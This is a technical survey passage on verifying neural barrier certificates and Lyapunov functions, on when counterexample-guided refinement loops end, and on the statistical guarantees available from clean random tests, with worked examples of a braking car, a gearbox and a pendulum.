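| 128, 256, 128 | 144.7 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

Linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than dReal in the two cases where dReal finished. Network size alone is a poor predictor of difficulty, since times for networks with two layers of 64 neurons ranged from 1.7 seconds to 36 minutes. The program had to split most where B or its rate condition was close to zero. All six networks were valid, so the table does not measure how quickly the method finds counterexamples, which a learning loop must do in every round except the last.

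### Exact checks for ReLU networks

A ReLU network is made of flat pieces, like the third candidate for the braking car. Within each piece the slopes of B are constant, so the rate condition is only as complicated as the system's own equations. The edges between pieces are harder to handle because the slope changes abruptly there, leaving B without an ordinary derivative.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact condition that covers the edges. In this paper, B is positive inside the envelope. No run can leave the envelope if and only if B is not falling at any boundary point, as calculated from the slopes of each piece that the boundary crosses there. A piece that the boundary only touches at a corner does not count. Because the condition is exact, a real violation refutes the certificate. Earlier methods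 used conditions that were sufficient but not necessary, so a failed check did not show that the certificate was wrong.

Their program first finds one piece on the boundary by repeatedly halving a line between a safe and an unsafe state. It then moves from piece to neighbouring piece until it has covered the whole boundary. This works only if the boundary is connected. In each piece, an ordinary optimiser looks for a violation. If it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists. If only dReal reports a violation, the result is inconclusive, because the violation may be spurious.

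The program reached a verdict on all 24 test networks, refuting seven of them, but its running time grew quickly with network size. For a system with six state variables, a network with two layers of 8 neurons took 348 seconds, assuming again that the table is in seconds. Two layers of 10 took 1,953 seconds, and two layers of 12 took 31,113, almost nine hours. An earlier exact method ran for 4,381 seconds on the smallest of these networks without reaching a verdict, and ran out of memory on the largest.

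*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment et al., 2026) applies the same idea to Lyapunov functions and processes the pieces in parallel. It lists the pieces of a network more than 150 times faster than competing tools. To verify that the function is positive, it checks only the corners of each piece, because a linear function over a bounded piece is lowest at a corner. For the rate condition, it uses bounds and splitting on the true equations, whereas several earlier methods used piecewise-linear approximations.

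Working piece by piece can also give the learner more information per round. In one example with two state variables, a network of eight neurons divided the state space into 16 pieces. Hyperlyve returned counterexamples from the ten pieces that contained violations, while a solver that stops at the first violation would have returned only one counterexample.

Checking a ReLU Lyapunov function remains hard even with faster programs. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete. This means a violation is easy to confirm once found, but every known method for proving that none exists can take exponentially long in the worst case.

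### Making the loss itself the proof

Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step. Their loss uses guaranteed bounds over whole sets of states, whereas an ordinary loss measures violations at sampled states. It penalises the lowest value B could take anywhere in the unsafe set and the highest value it could take anywhere in the initial set. For the boundary, the program splits the state space, discards the parts where B cannot be zero, and bounds the rate of change in the rest. Once the loss reaches zero, all three conditions hold everywhere and training can stop. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same principle for systems with random disturbances.

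On each of 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, the method found a valid certificate from all ten random starting networks. The comparison below is with FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and solving.

| Benchmark | State variables | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL's success rate | FOSSIL's rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo | 4 | 0.5 s | 9.9 s | 100% | 4.9 |
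| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 s | 47.7 s | 80% | 17.4 |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 100% | 1.0 |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | 100% | 1.1 |

FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks, although Kranzlmüller and colleagues describe it as consistently slower. The number of state variables is a poor predictor of difficulty. On the nine-variable system, FOSSIL's first candidate was always valid, so the loop had nothing to correct. Set-based training took longest on the two-variable exponential system.

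The perfect success rate depended on choosing a suitable network for each benchmark. On the exponential system, a network with a single linear layer failed every time, much as a straight line did for the braking car. Deeper networks succeeded in up to 90 per cent of runs, depending on how finely the program divided the boundary.

Set-based training also doesn't produce counterexamples, which would give the engineer specific states to inspect. If the loss levels off above zero, the engineer cannot tell from the loss alone whether the bounds are too loose, the network is too small or the system is unsafe.

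### Learning the equations from one run

All these methods need equations for the system. Wooding and colleagues need only a list of functions that might appear in those equations. One of their examples has two state variables and six candidate functions, including sin² and an exponential. The next state is a weighted sum of these functions with unknown weights. Each recorded step gives one linear equation per state variable, so a short run (they used a single run of length 7) can determine all the weights exactly if it is varied enough.

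They also loosen the third condition. In their discrete-time version of an ordinary barrier certificate, B must never rise from one step to the next inside the envelope. They instead allow B to rise by up to a small amount ε in a single step, as long as it is no higher after k steps than it was before them. To compensate, B must exceed (k − 1)ε at every unsafe state. With k = 2 and ε = 0.1, B can climb to at most 0.1, and every unsafe state has a value above 0.1.

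They trained a network with four hidden neurons on 1,000 samples. The first candidate was positive at some initial states and too low in one corner of the unsafe region. After one counterexample and one retraining, dReal proved the second candidate with a δ of 0.001.

The same function fails the ordinary condition near the state (0.639, −2). With the published coefficients, B rises there from about −0.201 to −0.198 in one step, still far from the unsafe level. Wooding and colleagues conclude that only the looser conditions could give a valid solution. Their test shows this for only one function, and another network might have met the ordinary conditions.

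### When to try a cheap search first

A solver call is wasted if testing a few thousand random states would have exposed the violation. Early candidates often fail over large areas, as in the Hyperlyve example. Evaluating a small network at 10,000 states usually takes a fraction of a second, and an optimiser can then start from the states closest to violating a condition. The violations it finds are easy to confirm because the program evaluates the original conditions without a tolerance.

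Suppose a loop needs 17 rounds, as FOSSIL did on the larger Peruffo system, and each solver call takes 635 seconds, as dReal's fastest proof did in Vertovec and colleagues' table. The calls would take three hours. If a fast search finds the violations in all but three rounds, the solver calls take only 32 minutes. The time saved is probably smaller in practice, since solvers often finish sooner when a violation exists. For Chang and colleagues' pendulum, where all the solving took 0.6 seconds, a fast search would hardly have been worth adding.

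The search should also come before any other slow step. Ren and colleagues run their optimiser before dReal, but only after listing every piece of the boundary. Their nine-hour check of the six-variable system ended in a violation that a quick search at the start might have found much sooner.

The solver still has to run when the faster search finds no violations. Without the solver, the result would be no stronger than a falsifier's, which can't prove that no violations exist.

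### What the proof still assumes

The proof covers the equations, which may differ from the machine. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark on the stability of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. To make the problem easier for verifiers, its designers replaced the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A successful proof is therefore about the approximation, and would apply to the original equations only if the check also included a bound on the difference between the two. Wooding and colleagues' equations have a similar weakness, because they depend on noise-free data and a list containing every function the true system needs.

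The solver also checks only a bounded region of states. Wooding and colleagues assume that runs never leave the square where both state variables lie between −2 and 2. But under the published equations for their own example, a run that starts at (1.5, −1) leaves the square after 11 steps, and the proof does not cover what happens afterwards. The engineer can close this gap by treating the edge of the region as unsafe, so that the certificate must also prove that no run reaches it.

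Disturbances need a stated range as well. The braking example assumed a deceleration of exactly 8 metres per second squared. At 7, on a slightly slippery road, the third candidate fails at speeds above 22.4 metres per second, because B rises on the boundary there. If the deceleration can be anywhere from 7 to 9, the solver has to treat it as another unknown and search the whole range for a violation. The learner would then need a different candidate, and perhaps a larger network. The model also assumes the brakes work instantly. At 25 metres per second, a delay of 0.2 seconds would add 5 metres to the stopping distance.

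Finally, the tolerance can weaken the statement that the solver proves. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the verifier must show that a Lyapunov function shrinks by a tenth at every step, within an error of one millionth. This proves that the function keeps falling while it is above 0.00001, but not below that. Such a small gap may not matter in practice, but an 11-degree gap around an upright pendulum could. An engineer who reports a certificate as proved should therefore state the size of any excluded region and every condition relaxed to get the solver to finish.

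## Deciding when to stop

A falsifier that runs no simulations would find no violations, so every refinement loop would end after one round and accept the learner's first fit. A loop can therefore end with a wrong bound, and proving that it ends with a correct one would still not establish how many rounds it needs.

A loop with a good falsifier can also run forever. In the stopping-distance example, the first candidate is 29.1 metres and the true maximum is 152.9 metres. Suppose each new run closes half of the remaining gap, so that the next candidates are 91.0, 122.0 and 137.4 metres. Each run is a real violation and correctly raises the bound, but the bound never reaches 152.9 metres, so there is always another violation to find. After ten rounds, the bound is still 12 centimetres too low.

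The learner can limit the number of corrections by rounding every bound up to a whole metre. The candidates can then only go from 30 to 153 metres, which allows at most 123 corrections. However, the final bound may be up to a metre too loose.

### Finitely many candidates

Jha and Seshia give the general version of this argument. The loop must end with a correct candidate if there are finitely many candidates, one of them is correct, and every wrong candidate leads to a new example that rules out at least one more. A verifier meets the last condition, but a falsifier may not, because it can miss violations.

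The number of candidates is a poor guide to how many rounds to expect. Jha and Seshia prove that when only one candidate is correct, no loop can guarantee to identify it from fewer examples than the teaching dimension, a measure from learning theory. This is the number of labelled examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the correct candidate when it is the hardest one to teach. Suppose the candidates are speed limits in whole miles per hour from 0 to 200, and the correct one is 118. The teacher needs two examples, one showing that 118 is safe and one showing that 119 isn't.

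The learner may need many more counterexamples, because a falsifier doesn't select them for how informative they are. A learner that starts with a limit of 200 and lowers it by 1 after each counterexample needs 82 of them to reach 118.

For some sets of candidates, even a helpful teacher needs many examples. Suppose at most one of 1,000 boxes of states is unsafe. The teacher has to show all 1,000 boxes to establish that none is unsafe. This is the worst case for these 1,001 candidates, because the teaching dimension is never more than the number of candidates minus one. The falsifier has a similar problem with an isolated fault, such as the planted brake fault, which can't be detected from nearby inputs.

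### Infinitely many candidates

Most envelopes have real-valued parameters, which allow infinitely many candidates, so there is no general guarantee that the loop ends. Jha and Seshia find that the sets of candidates a learner can eventually get right depend on the kind of counterexample and on how much the learner can remember.

A learner gains no extra power from always receiving the smallest counterexample, because it could find that one itself by asking more questions. Receiving it might still save time, which this analysis doesn't account for. A fixed limit on the size of counterexamples reduces what the learner can achieve. For example, a falsifier that only simulates 60 seconds of driving cannot distinguish a system that first fails at 80 seconds from one that never fails.

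Another common practice is to simulate only for as long as the longest known good run. This misses every violation if they all take longer than that to appear. The cutoff can also help a learner with limited memory. It makes the falsifier's answers depend on the earlier good examples, so the learner can recover examples it no longer stores by choosing suitable queries. A learner with unlimited memory does not gain this advantage.

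In this theory, a learner succeeds if it eventually settles on a correct candidate, even if it never detects that it has done so and keeps requesting counterexamples forever.

### Cutting down the parameter space

Some loops over infinitely many candidates are guaranteed to end because each counterexample rules out a large share of them. The braking car from the previous section is an example. Its candidates had the form B = kv − d, where v is the speed and d is the gap. Suppose k can initially be anywhere between 0 and 10, and B must decrease at every state, which is stricter than a barrier certificate requires.

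The learner tries the midpoint, k = 5. The solver returns the initial state with a gap of 65 metres and a speed of 25 metres per second, where B is 60 but should be zero or less. Only values of k up to 2.6 correct this, so the learner discards the rest and tries 1.3. With k = 1.3, B rises by 14.6 per second at a speed of 25 metres per second, and only values above 3.125 correct that. No value of k meets both conditions, so two counterexamples have ruled out infinitely many candidates.

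With more parameters, the interval becomes a many-sided shape, and each counterexample cuts off part of it along a plane. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) uses this to learn functions whose value a controller can decrease from any state. A candidate is a weighted sum of fixed terms such as x² and xy, and the weights are the parameters. When the verifier finds a state where the candidate fails, an existing controller, called the demonstrator, supplies an input for that state. Later candidates must be positive at that state and decrease under that input. Both conditions are linear inequalities in the weights, so each cut is flat.

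How much a cut removes depends on where the candidate was. A candidate near the edge of the shape may take only a sliver with it. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan therefore choose the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the shape. The cut always removes the candidate itself, and by a known theorem it also removes at least 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of parameters. (This cannot hold for very small r. With two parameters it promises half, but a cut through the centre of a triangle may remove only four ninths.)

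The limit on the number of rounds rests on several assumptions:

- The candidates are linear in their parameters, which start inside a bounded box.
- Every failed check returns a counterexample that excludes the current candidate.
- The learner finds the exact centre each time.
- The learner gives up when the remaining volume falls below that of a tiny box.

If the starting box has sides of length 2Δ and the tiny box has sides of length 2δ, the loop ends within r × ln(Δ/δ) / (−ln(1 − 1/r)) rounds.

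One of the paper's examples, a cart on a spring that the controller steadies by rotating a weight, has ten parameters. Suppose each parameter starts between −10 and 10, and the tiny box extends 0.001 either side of its centre. The ratio Δ/δ is then 10⁴, so the volume has to shrink by a factor of 10⁴⁰. If each round leaves at most nine tenths of the volume, this takes at most ln(10⁴⁰)/ln(1/0.9) ≈ 92.1/0.1054, or about 874 rounds.

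A second version of the theorem uses the volume of the ellipsoid, which shrinks by at least a ninth each round however many parameters there are. This improves the limit only slightly for ten parameters, to about 782 rounds, but for 100 parameters it lowers the limit from about 91,600 to 7,820. Choosing the shape's centre of gravity would remove at least 36 per cent of the volume each round and lower the limit for ten parameters to about 200 rounds, but finding that point takes a great deal of computation.

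If the loop stops without finding a valid function, it has ruled out only functions that agree with the demonstrator's inputs and would still agree if their weights shifted slightly. A valid function may still exist that needs different inputs, or whose weights have almost no room to vary.

### Limits and actual rounds

In practice, the loop can finish long before these limits. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) uses a different centre, the point that maximises the product of its distances to the constraints. The limit then grows with n³/ε², where n is the size of the matrix of parameters and ε is the radius of a ball that fits inside the set of valid functions. In one example, n is 6. With ε at 0.1, n³/ε² is 21,600, but the loop found a valid function in 14 rounds.

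That limit applies only if a valid function exists. If none does, the loop is not guaranteed to end, although it did in practice. On the same system, the loop ruled out a simpler template after 4 rounds and a slightly richer one after 7.

A run with fewer rounds can take longer. The 14 rounds took 4,380 seconds. When Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues described the same system to the solver in a different form, the loop needed 20 rounds but only 369 seconds.

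Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan report significantly fewer rounds when the verifier returns the counterexample that violates the condition by the largest amount, though they could not prove a better limit on the number of rounds.

### Counterexamples with several remedies

The braking example ended quickly because B had to fall everywhere, whereas a true barrier certificate only has to fall where B is zero. At k = 1.3, the solver can return the state with a gap of 32.5 metres and a speed of 25, where B is zero and rising. But any other value of k moves the boundary away from that state, so the counterexample rules out only k = 1.3. The learner can keep trying new values below 2.6 forever, and the solver will refute each one with a different state.

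*Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) deals with a similar difficulty. Its candidate is the maximum of m linear functions. When the candidate fails at a state, the learner can either correct the function that is largest there or raise one of the others above it. Each remedy alone gives linear constraints, but allowing a choice among them does not. The program therefore creates m branches, one for each remedy, and continues the search in all of them.

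The basic version may never end. Using ellipsoid centres and setting a minimum size for the remaining set guarantees that it ends, but the limit can be too large to be useful in practice. For four linear functions of two state variables and a minimum radius of 0.001, the tree can be 413 levels deep and contain about 10²⁴⁹ nodes. A much better general method is unlikely, because finding such a function is NP-hard even for two linear pieces. In one test, Berger and Sankaranarayanan found an eight-piece function in about a minute by using the centre of the largest ball instead of the ellipsoid. That centre is easier to compute but has weaker theoretical guarantees.

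### Running out of grid points

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) limits the number of rounds by counting the possible counterexamples instead of the candidates. The method learns a contraction metric, a measure of distance under which nearby runs of a system move closer together at a guaranteed rate. The verifier calculates a test value at each point of a grid, and a value of zero or less means the contraction condition holds there. To cover the states between grid points, the verifier requires the values to be below zero by a margin. If the test value can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and no state is more than 0.01 from a grid point, then a value of −0.02 or less at every grid point proves the condition everywhere.

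The loop is guaranteed to end if some candidate has enough margin at every point, the learner always finds a candidate with enough margin at all the points it has stored, and each rejection returns a grid point where the candidate's margin really is too small. Each returned point must be new because the candidate already has enough margin at the stored points, so the loop ends at the latest when it has used up the grid.

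A grid with 401 points along each axis has 160,801 points for a system with two state variables and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for a system with six. At one round per second, the larger grid could take 130 million years. Preciado warns that the limit "can be enormous" and says nothing about practical training time. The learner used in the experiments takes a fixed number of training steps, so it may fail to fit the stored points. Preciado does not claim that it must finish.

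### Neural networks and incomplete falsifiers

The cutting argument fails for neural networks because their output is not linear in their weights. A counterexample removes an irregular region of weights, and no choice of centre guarantees how large that region is. Training may also fail to satisfy all the stored counterexamples even when suitable weights exist, so it can return a network that was already refuted. Berger and Sankaranarayanan note that an earlier loop for ReLU networks is not guaranteed to converge.

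A computer can represent only finitely many networks, but there are too many for this limit to help in practice. A network with 64 weights, each stored in 32 bits, has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible settings, or about 10⁶¹⁶.

The limit on the number of rounds still holds when a falsifier replaces the verifier, because every real counterexample removes as much of the parameter space as before. A missed violation only makes the loop end sooner, with a wrong candidate.

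| Candidates | Checker | Must the loop end? | Is an accepted candidate correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many, never repeated | Verifier | Yes | Yes, for the model |
| Flat cuts through the centre, with a minimum size | Verifier | Yes | Yes, for the model |
| Flat cuts through the centre, with a minimum size | Falsifier | Yes | Unknown |
| Neural network | Verifier | No | Yes, for the model |
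| Neural network | Falsifier | No | Unknown |

Even a weak falsifier can show that a template contains no valid candidate, as long as the counterexamples it finds are real and together rule out every parameter value. But a solver that returns spurious counterexamples may reject a template that does contain a valid candidate.

### A premature stop in the gearbox model

Jin and colleagues give an example of a loop that ended too early. They used requirement mining on their simulated car to find the shortest time the gearbox stays in second gear, with the template "whenever the car shifts into second gear, it stays there for at least T seconds". They ran the loop three times, changing only the number of random inputs from which the falsifier started its local searches.

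| Random starts | Final bound | Rounds | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.05 s | 5 | 77 |
| 100 | 0.1367 s | 7 | 243 |
| 1,000 | 0.0586 s | 8 | 1,246 |

All three loops ended normally, when a search found no violation. But the third loop found a run in which the gearbox left second gear after about 0.06 seconds, on its way from first to third, which violates the bounds from the other two loops. The first loop's bound was about 18 times too long, and an engineer could not have discovered this from that loop's results alone.

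Jin and colleagues say the early stops happen because the robustness of requirements about gears is flat. The result then depends mostly on whether a starting point happens to be near a violation.

The same falsifier found the car's top speed correctly from a single start, so a search budget that is ample for one template can be far too small for another, even on the same model. There is also no good reason to think that 0.0586 seconds is the true minimum. Increasing the number of starts from 100 to 1,000 cut the bound by more than half, and another tenfold increase might lower it again.

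Jin and colleagues also say they verified that the gearbox cannot briefly enter second gear and then return to its previous gear, which would be undesirable. If they used the same falsifier, this means only that it searched for a violation and found none, as when it accepted 1.05 seconds.

### A practical stopping rule

None of the theorems can tell an engineer with a falsifier that the final bound is right. The following procedure makes a premature stop less likely, though it cannot rule one out:

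1. Before the first round, choose the tolerance, the search budgets and a limit on the total time.
2. Use a small budget in ordinary rounds, while violations are easy to find.
3. When a small search finds nothing, run one at least ten times larger on the same candidate.
4. If that finds nothing either, search again with new random seeds, then with a different search method and a different input format.
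5. If any search finds a violation, correct the candidate and go back to step 2.
6. Otherwise, repeat the whole loop from a different first trace. Stop if the two final bounds agree within the tolerance.

The factor of ten comes from the stopping-distance example, where each of the first two corrections made violations between 6 and 20 times rarer. A budget just large enough to find the last violation is probably too small to find the next one. For the peak pressure of the revised diesel engine, Jin and colleagues budgeted 2,000 simulations for the final search, out of 4,733 for the whole loop.

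Rerunning a search with new seeds is the easiest extra check, but it only repeats the same kind of search. Running the five-start gearbox search with 20 different seeds would explore about as much as one search with 100 starts, and would probably end near 0.14 seconds instead of 0.06. A different method can find violations that the first systematically misses, as FReaK did on the steam condenser, and a different input format allows inputs that the first format excluded.

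Agreement between the loops' final bounds is useful evidence only if the loops had a fair chance of reaching different ones. Loops built on random sampling, for example, could all reach the car's false limit of 120 miles per hour. A better test of stability is to increase the search tenfold and see whether the bound moves. The gearbox bound clearly fails this test. The top speed of 155.5 miles per hour passes, since it was the same with 120 simulations as with 2,362.

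If the loop reaches its time limit first, the engineer should report it as unfinished. At that point, either a counterexample has refuted the latest candidate, or the candidate is a correction that no search has fully tested.

### Signs of trouble

If a candidate comes back after a counterexample has refuted it, something is wrong. One cause is that the learner discards earlier counterexamples. Suppose the learner for the braking car keeps only the latest one. The first counterexample requires k to be at most 2.6, so the learner tries 2. The next requires k to be above 3.125, so it tries 4, which brings back the first counterexample. The learner can alternate between 2 and 4 forever, whereas one that kept both counterexamples would find that no value of k works.

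The remedy is to test every new candidate against all the stored counterexamples before searching for new ones. This check usually takes no new simulations. It is especially important for neural networks because training minimises an average over thousands of samples, so a network can violate an old counterexample with hardly any effect on the loss. If the network still violates any stored counterexamples, it needs more training, or perhaps more neurons, before it is worth running more simulations to search again.

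The same candidate may also come back because training has nothing left to correct. Suppose the verifier requires a test value of −0.05, but training stops correcting at −0.01. A candidate whose worst value is −0.03 is valid, but the verifier rejects it and training leaves it unchanged, however many points the loop adds. Preciado points out that the metric may not need to change in such cases. A finer grid, or a tighter estimate of how fast the test value varies, may be enough to prove that it is valid.

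Making the training margin stricter can cause another problem if the learner can multiply the whole function by a constant. Doubling the function changes the worst value from −0.03 to −0.06, which looks like progress, but it also doubles the required margin from −0.05 to −0.10. The values can grow indefinitely while the verifier keeps rejecting essentially the same candidate. Dividing the test value by a measure of the function's size prevents this. In Preciado's matched experiments, however, neither this correction nor linking the training margin to the verifier's margin led to more certified candidates, so growing values were probably not the main obstacle there.

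When refining a bound on a system's outputs, the engineer should plot the bound after each round. In the stopping-distance example, it rises by 50.8, 51.2 and 21.8 metres before it settles. If the steps don't shrink, the signal may have no useful bound, as with the diesel engine whose pressure never settled. If there are many tiny steps, the falsifier is probably stopping at the first violation it finds. Having it use its whole budget and return the worst run should save rounds.

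## What can be claimed when the search finds nothing

When the loop stops, the engineer has an envelope for which the last searches found no violations. Any stronger claim needs extra assumptions, extra tests or both.

### Why there is no general guarantee

No program can decide in every case whether a system that mixes continuous motion with discrete switching has a violation, because such systems can simulate computers. Their continuous variables can store a program's numbers, and each switch can carry out one instruction. An engineer could therefore design a system that becomes unsafe exactly when a given program halts. A method that always decided whether such systems are safe would also decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

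Solvers can still find proofs for particular models. But when a falsifier treats the system as a black box, its tests cannot rule out a system that produces the same traces on every input tried, however many there are, and fails on an untried one. Corso and colleagues note that proving the absence of failures in a black box may take infinitely many samples.

A finite search can easily miss a small violating region. Suppose the inputs that violate the envelope have a total probability of 0.001. The chance that 1,500 independent random tests all miss them is 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or 22 per cent. If the total probability is 0.0001, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

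### What clean random tests show

The same formula can also give a guarantee. Let p be the probability that a random run violates the envelope. N independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which gets smaller as p grows. At some value of p it falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

If all N tests are clean, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the violation probability is below about 3/N, which is 0.2 per cent for 1,500 tests and 0.1 per cent for 3,000. The 95 per cent means that if the true probability were 0.2 per cent or more, at most one in 20 series of 1,500 tests would come out clean.

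Corso and colleagues give a different formula, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value. The formula is valid, but for rare failures it requires far more tests than necessary. By that formula, 1,500 clean tests support an upper limit of 3.5 per cent on the failure rate, and a limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 1.8 million tests.

Even the better formula only bounds the violation rate at 0.2 per cent per trip, so a fleet that makes a million trips could have 2,000 violations. Lowering the bound to one violation per million trips would take about three million tests with no violations.

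The claim can also be true when the envelope is false. For the braking car, 1,500 random tests of the false 150-metre bound would usually find no violation. The engineer would then correctly report that fewer than 0.2 per cent of stops exceed 150 metres, although the longest stop is 152.9 metres.

### Why the falsifier's own runs do not count

The formula does not apply to the last search of the loop, even if that search also consisted of 1,500 clean runs, because the falsifier chose each input using earlier results. As with the planted brake fault, a search that goes straight to the fastest car on the slipperiest road may miss a fault elsewhere. If that fault affected 1 per cent of inputs, the formula would still give a limit of 0.2 per cent. A set of 1,500 independent random tests would miss such a fault only about three times in ten million.

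A falsifier search that finds no violation may well be stronger evidence than the same number of random tests, since it looks where violations are likely. But that result alone doesn't give the probability of a violation. Engineers can estimate this probability roughly by planting violations and measuring how often the falsifier finds them. Suppose an engineer thinks there is an even chance that a violation exists, and the falsifier finds comparable planted violations in 80 per cent of searches. By Bayes' rule, one search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a violation from 50 to 17 per cent, and three independent ones lower it to 0.8 per cent. However, if half of the possible violations are of a kind the falsifier can never find, the probability stays above 33 per cent however often the engineer repeats the search. The gearbox bound of 1.05 seconds that Jin and colleagues obtained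 from a weak search was wrong for much the same reason.

The traces that the learner used for fitting don't count as clean tests. The learner fitted the envelope to contain them, so they would show no violations even if the envelope were useless. In an extreme case, an envelope with enough parameters could contain the recorded traces and nothing else, so almost every new trace would violate it.

An engineer can concentrate on dangerous inputs without losing the guarantee, provided the sampling rule is fixed in advance. Corso and colleagues describe importance sampling, which draws dangerous inputs more often and weights each violation to compensate. If slippery roads make up 1 per cent of driving and half of the tests, a violation on a slippery road counts as 0.02 of a violation. But when no test fails, the estimated violation rate is zero whatever the weights, so it does not help in setting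 a limit on the true rate.

In that case, treating the two kinds of road separately is simpler. The 750 clean tests on slippery roads put the violation probability there below 0.4 per cent, so slippery roads add at most 0.004 percentage points to the total. The other 750 tests put the violation probability on ordinary roads below about 0.4 per cent, a looser limit than 1,500 tests would have given.

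### Freezing the envelope and testing it afresh

To get a limit that holds, the engineer should separate the final test from the refinement loop:

1. Finish the loop, then freeze the envelope, the controller and the simulator.
2. Write down how often different inputs occur in operation, and choose the number of tests and the confidence level.
3. Draw that many new inputs independently from this distribution and simulate them all.
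4. If every trace satisfies the envelope, report the limit from the formula.

If one of 1,500 traces violates the envelope, the engineer can still report an upper limit on the violation rate, but it rises from 0.2 to 0.32 per cent. The violation also shows that the envelope is false, and most engineers will want to correct it. The corrected envelope needs a new test with new inputs, because the violating trace is now part of the fitting data.

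Correcting the envelope and retesting it until a test comes out clean weakens the guarantee. Suppose each corrected envelope still has a violation probability of 0.2 per cent. Each one has a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of ten passes is 40 per cent. One remedy is to divide the 5 per cent among the attempts in advance, with 2.5 per cent for the first, 1.25 per cent for the second, and so on. For a limit of 0.2 per cent on the violation probability, the first test then needs about 1,840 clean runs, and each later test about 350 more than the one before.

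### Part-X and its upper bounds of zero

Part-X, an algorithm in the competition tool Ψ-TaLiRo, is designed to provide a guarantee from an adaptive search. It divides the input space into regions, simulates some inputs in each, and fits a separate Gaussian process to the robustness values there. It keeps dividing and sampling the regions that it cannot yet classify as satisfying or violating. It then uses the fitted models to estimate the share of the input space that violates the requirement, with a 95 per cent confidence interval.

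In the ARCH-COMP 2026 report by Khandait and colleagues, several of the intervals run from zero to zero for requirements that are known to have violations. This weakens the idea's appeal, which is that a narrow interval close to zero would be just what an engineer needs after a search that finds nothing. The table gives the results with stepped inputs. The last column is calculated from the report's figures for random testing, assuming that every unsuccessful trial used all 1,500 simulations.

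| Requirement | Part-X trials that found a violation | Part-X interval | Violations in random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (car's top speed) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% | 0 in 15,000 |
| AT52 (time in second gear) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 10 in 741, or 1.3% |
| CC4 (gap between last two cars) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 in 15,000 |
| CCx (all gaps between five cars) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 6 in about 8,400, or 0.07% |

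The upper bound of zero for CC4 is wrong because other tools and a different algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo found violations. For CCx and AT52, Part-X found violations in every trial and still gave an upper bound of zero. With free-format inputs, it found violations of CCx in nine trials out of ten and gave the same upper bound. The steam condenser also has an upper bound of zero with free-format inputs, although FReaK had found a violation of that requirement a year earlier.

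Rounding cannot explain the zeros, because the report prints these numbers in scientific notation, which would show even one part in a billion. A more likely cause is the way Part-X estimates the share. Its settings specify 20 rounds of 500 evaluations each. If none of these 10,000 evaluations comes out negative, the estimated share and its apparent variation are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. But 10,000 independent tests without a negative result would only support an upper limit of 0.03 per cent.

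The Gaussian processes may also be wrong about the regions between the simulated inputs. Part-X assumes that robustness is locally continuous, but robustness jumps when a requirement involves gears. That could explain AT52, but probably not CCx, which concerns only distances between cars. For CCx, the difficulty is more likely to be the size of the input space. An input for the five cars consists of 40 numbers, so halving the range of each number once would create about a trillion regions, and Part-X had at most 2,000 simulations to cover them.

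Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these results in depth. Until somebody explains the zeros, an upper bound of zero from Part-X is best read as "the model predicts no violations". For CC4, the 15,000 random tests that found no violations support a weaker claim that is consistent with all the results: fewer than 0.02 per cent of random stepped inputs violate the requirement.

Even a correct interval would describe the volume of inputs that cause violations, which can differ greatly from the probability of a violation in use. The inputs that break AT1 fill only a tiny part of the input space, but a driver who floors the accelerator for 20 seconds produces one every time.

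### Guarantees for a bound fitted to recorded behaviour

An engineer with limited driving logs may want to fit the bound to all of them, leaving none for testing, and still say how well it will hold for other drivers. Chen and colleagues do this for their environment bounds with a theorem about random convex programs. A convex program is an optimisation problem in which every local minimum is also a global one, and it is random when its constraints come from random data. Here, each positive snapshot adds the constraint that the bound must contain that snapshot.

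Only a few of these constraints determine the result. In the intersection example, the learned speed limit of 9 metres per second comes from the fastest recorded car, and deleting the slower cars would leave it unchanged. When the bound uses p features, at most p + 2 snapshots can determine the fit. A new snapshot that falls outside the bound would have changed the fit if it had been included, so it would have been one of those few. If all the snapshots are drawn independently from the same distribution, the new one is no more likely to be among those few than any of the N old ones. Its chance of falling outside the bound is therefore at most (p + 2)/(N + 1) on average.

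The theorem turns this average into a limit with a confidence level. The probability that the bound will exclude more than a share ε of future snapshots is at most

Σ C(N, j) εʲ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʲ, summed from j = 0 to p + 2

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j snapshots from N. This is also the chance of getting at most p + 2 heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. With 10 features and 1,500 snapshots, the sum falls to 5 per cent when ε is about 1.3 per cent. So the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1.3 per cent of future snapshots will fall outside the bound. That is over six times the limit from 1,500 fresh tests, and matching the fresh tests would take about 9,700 snapshots.

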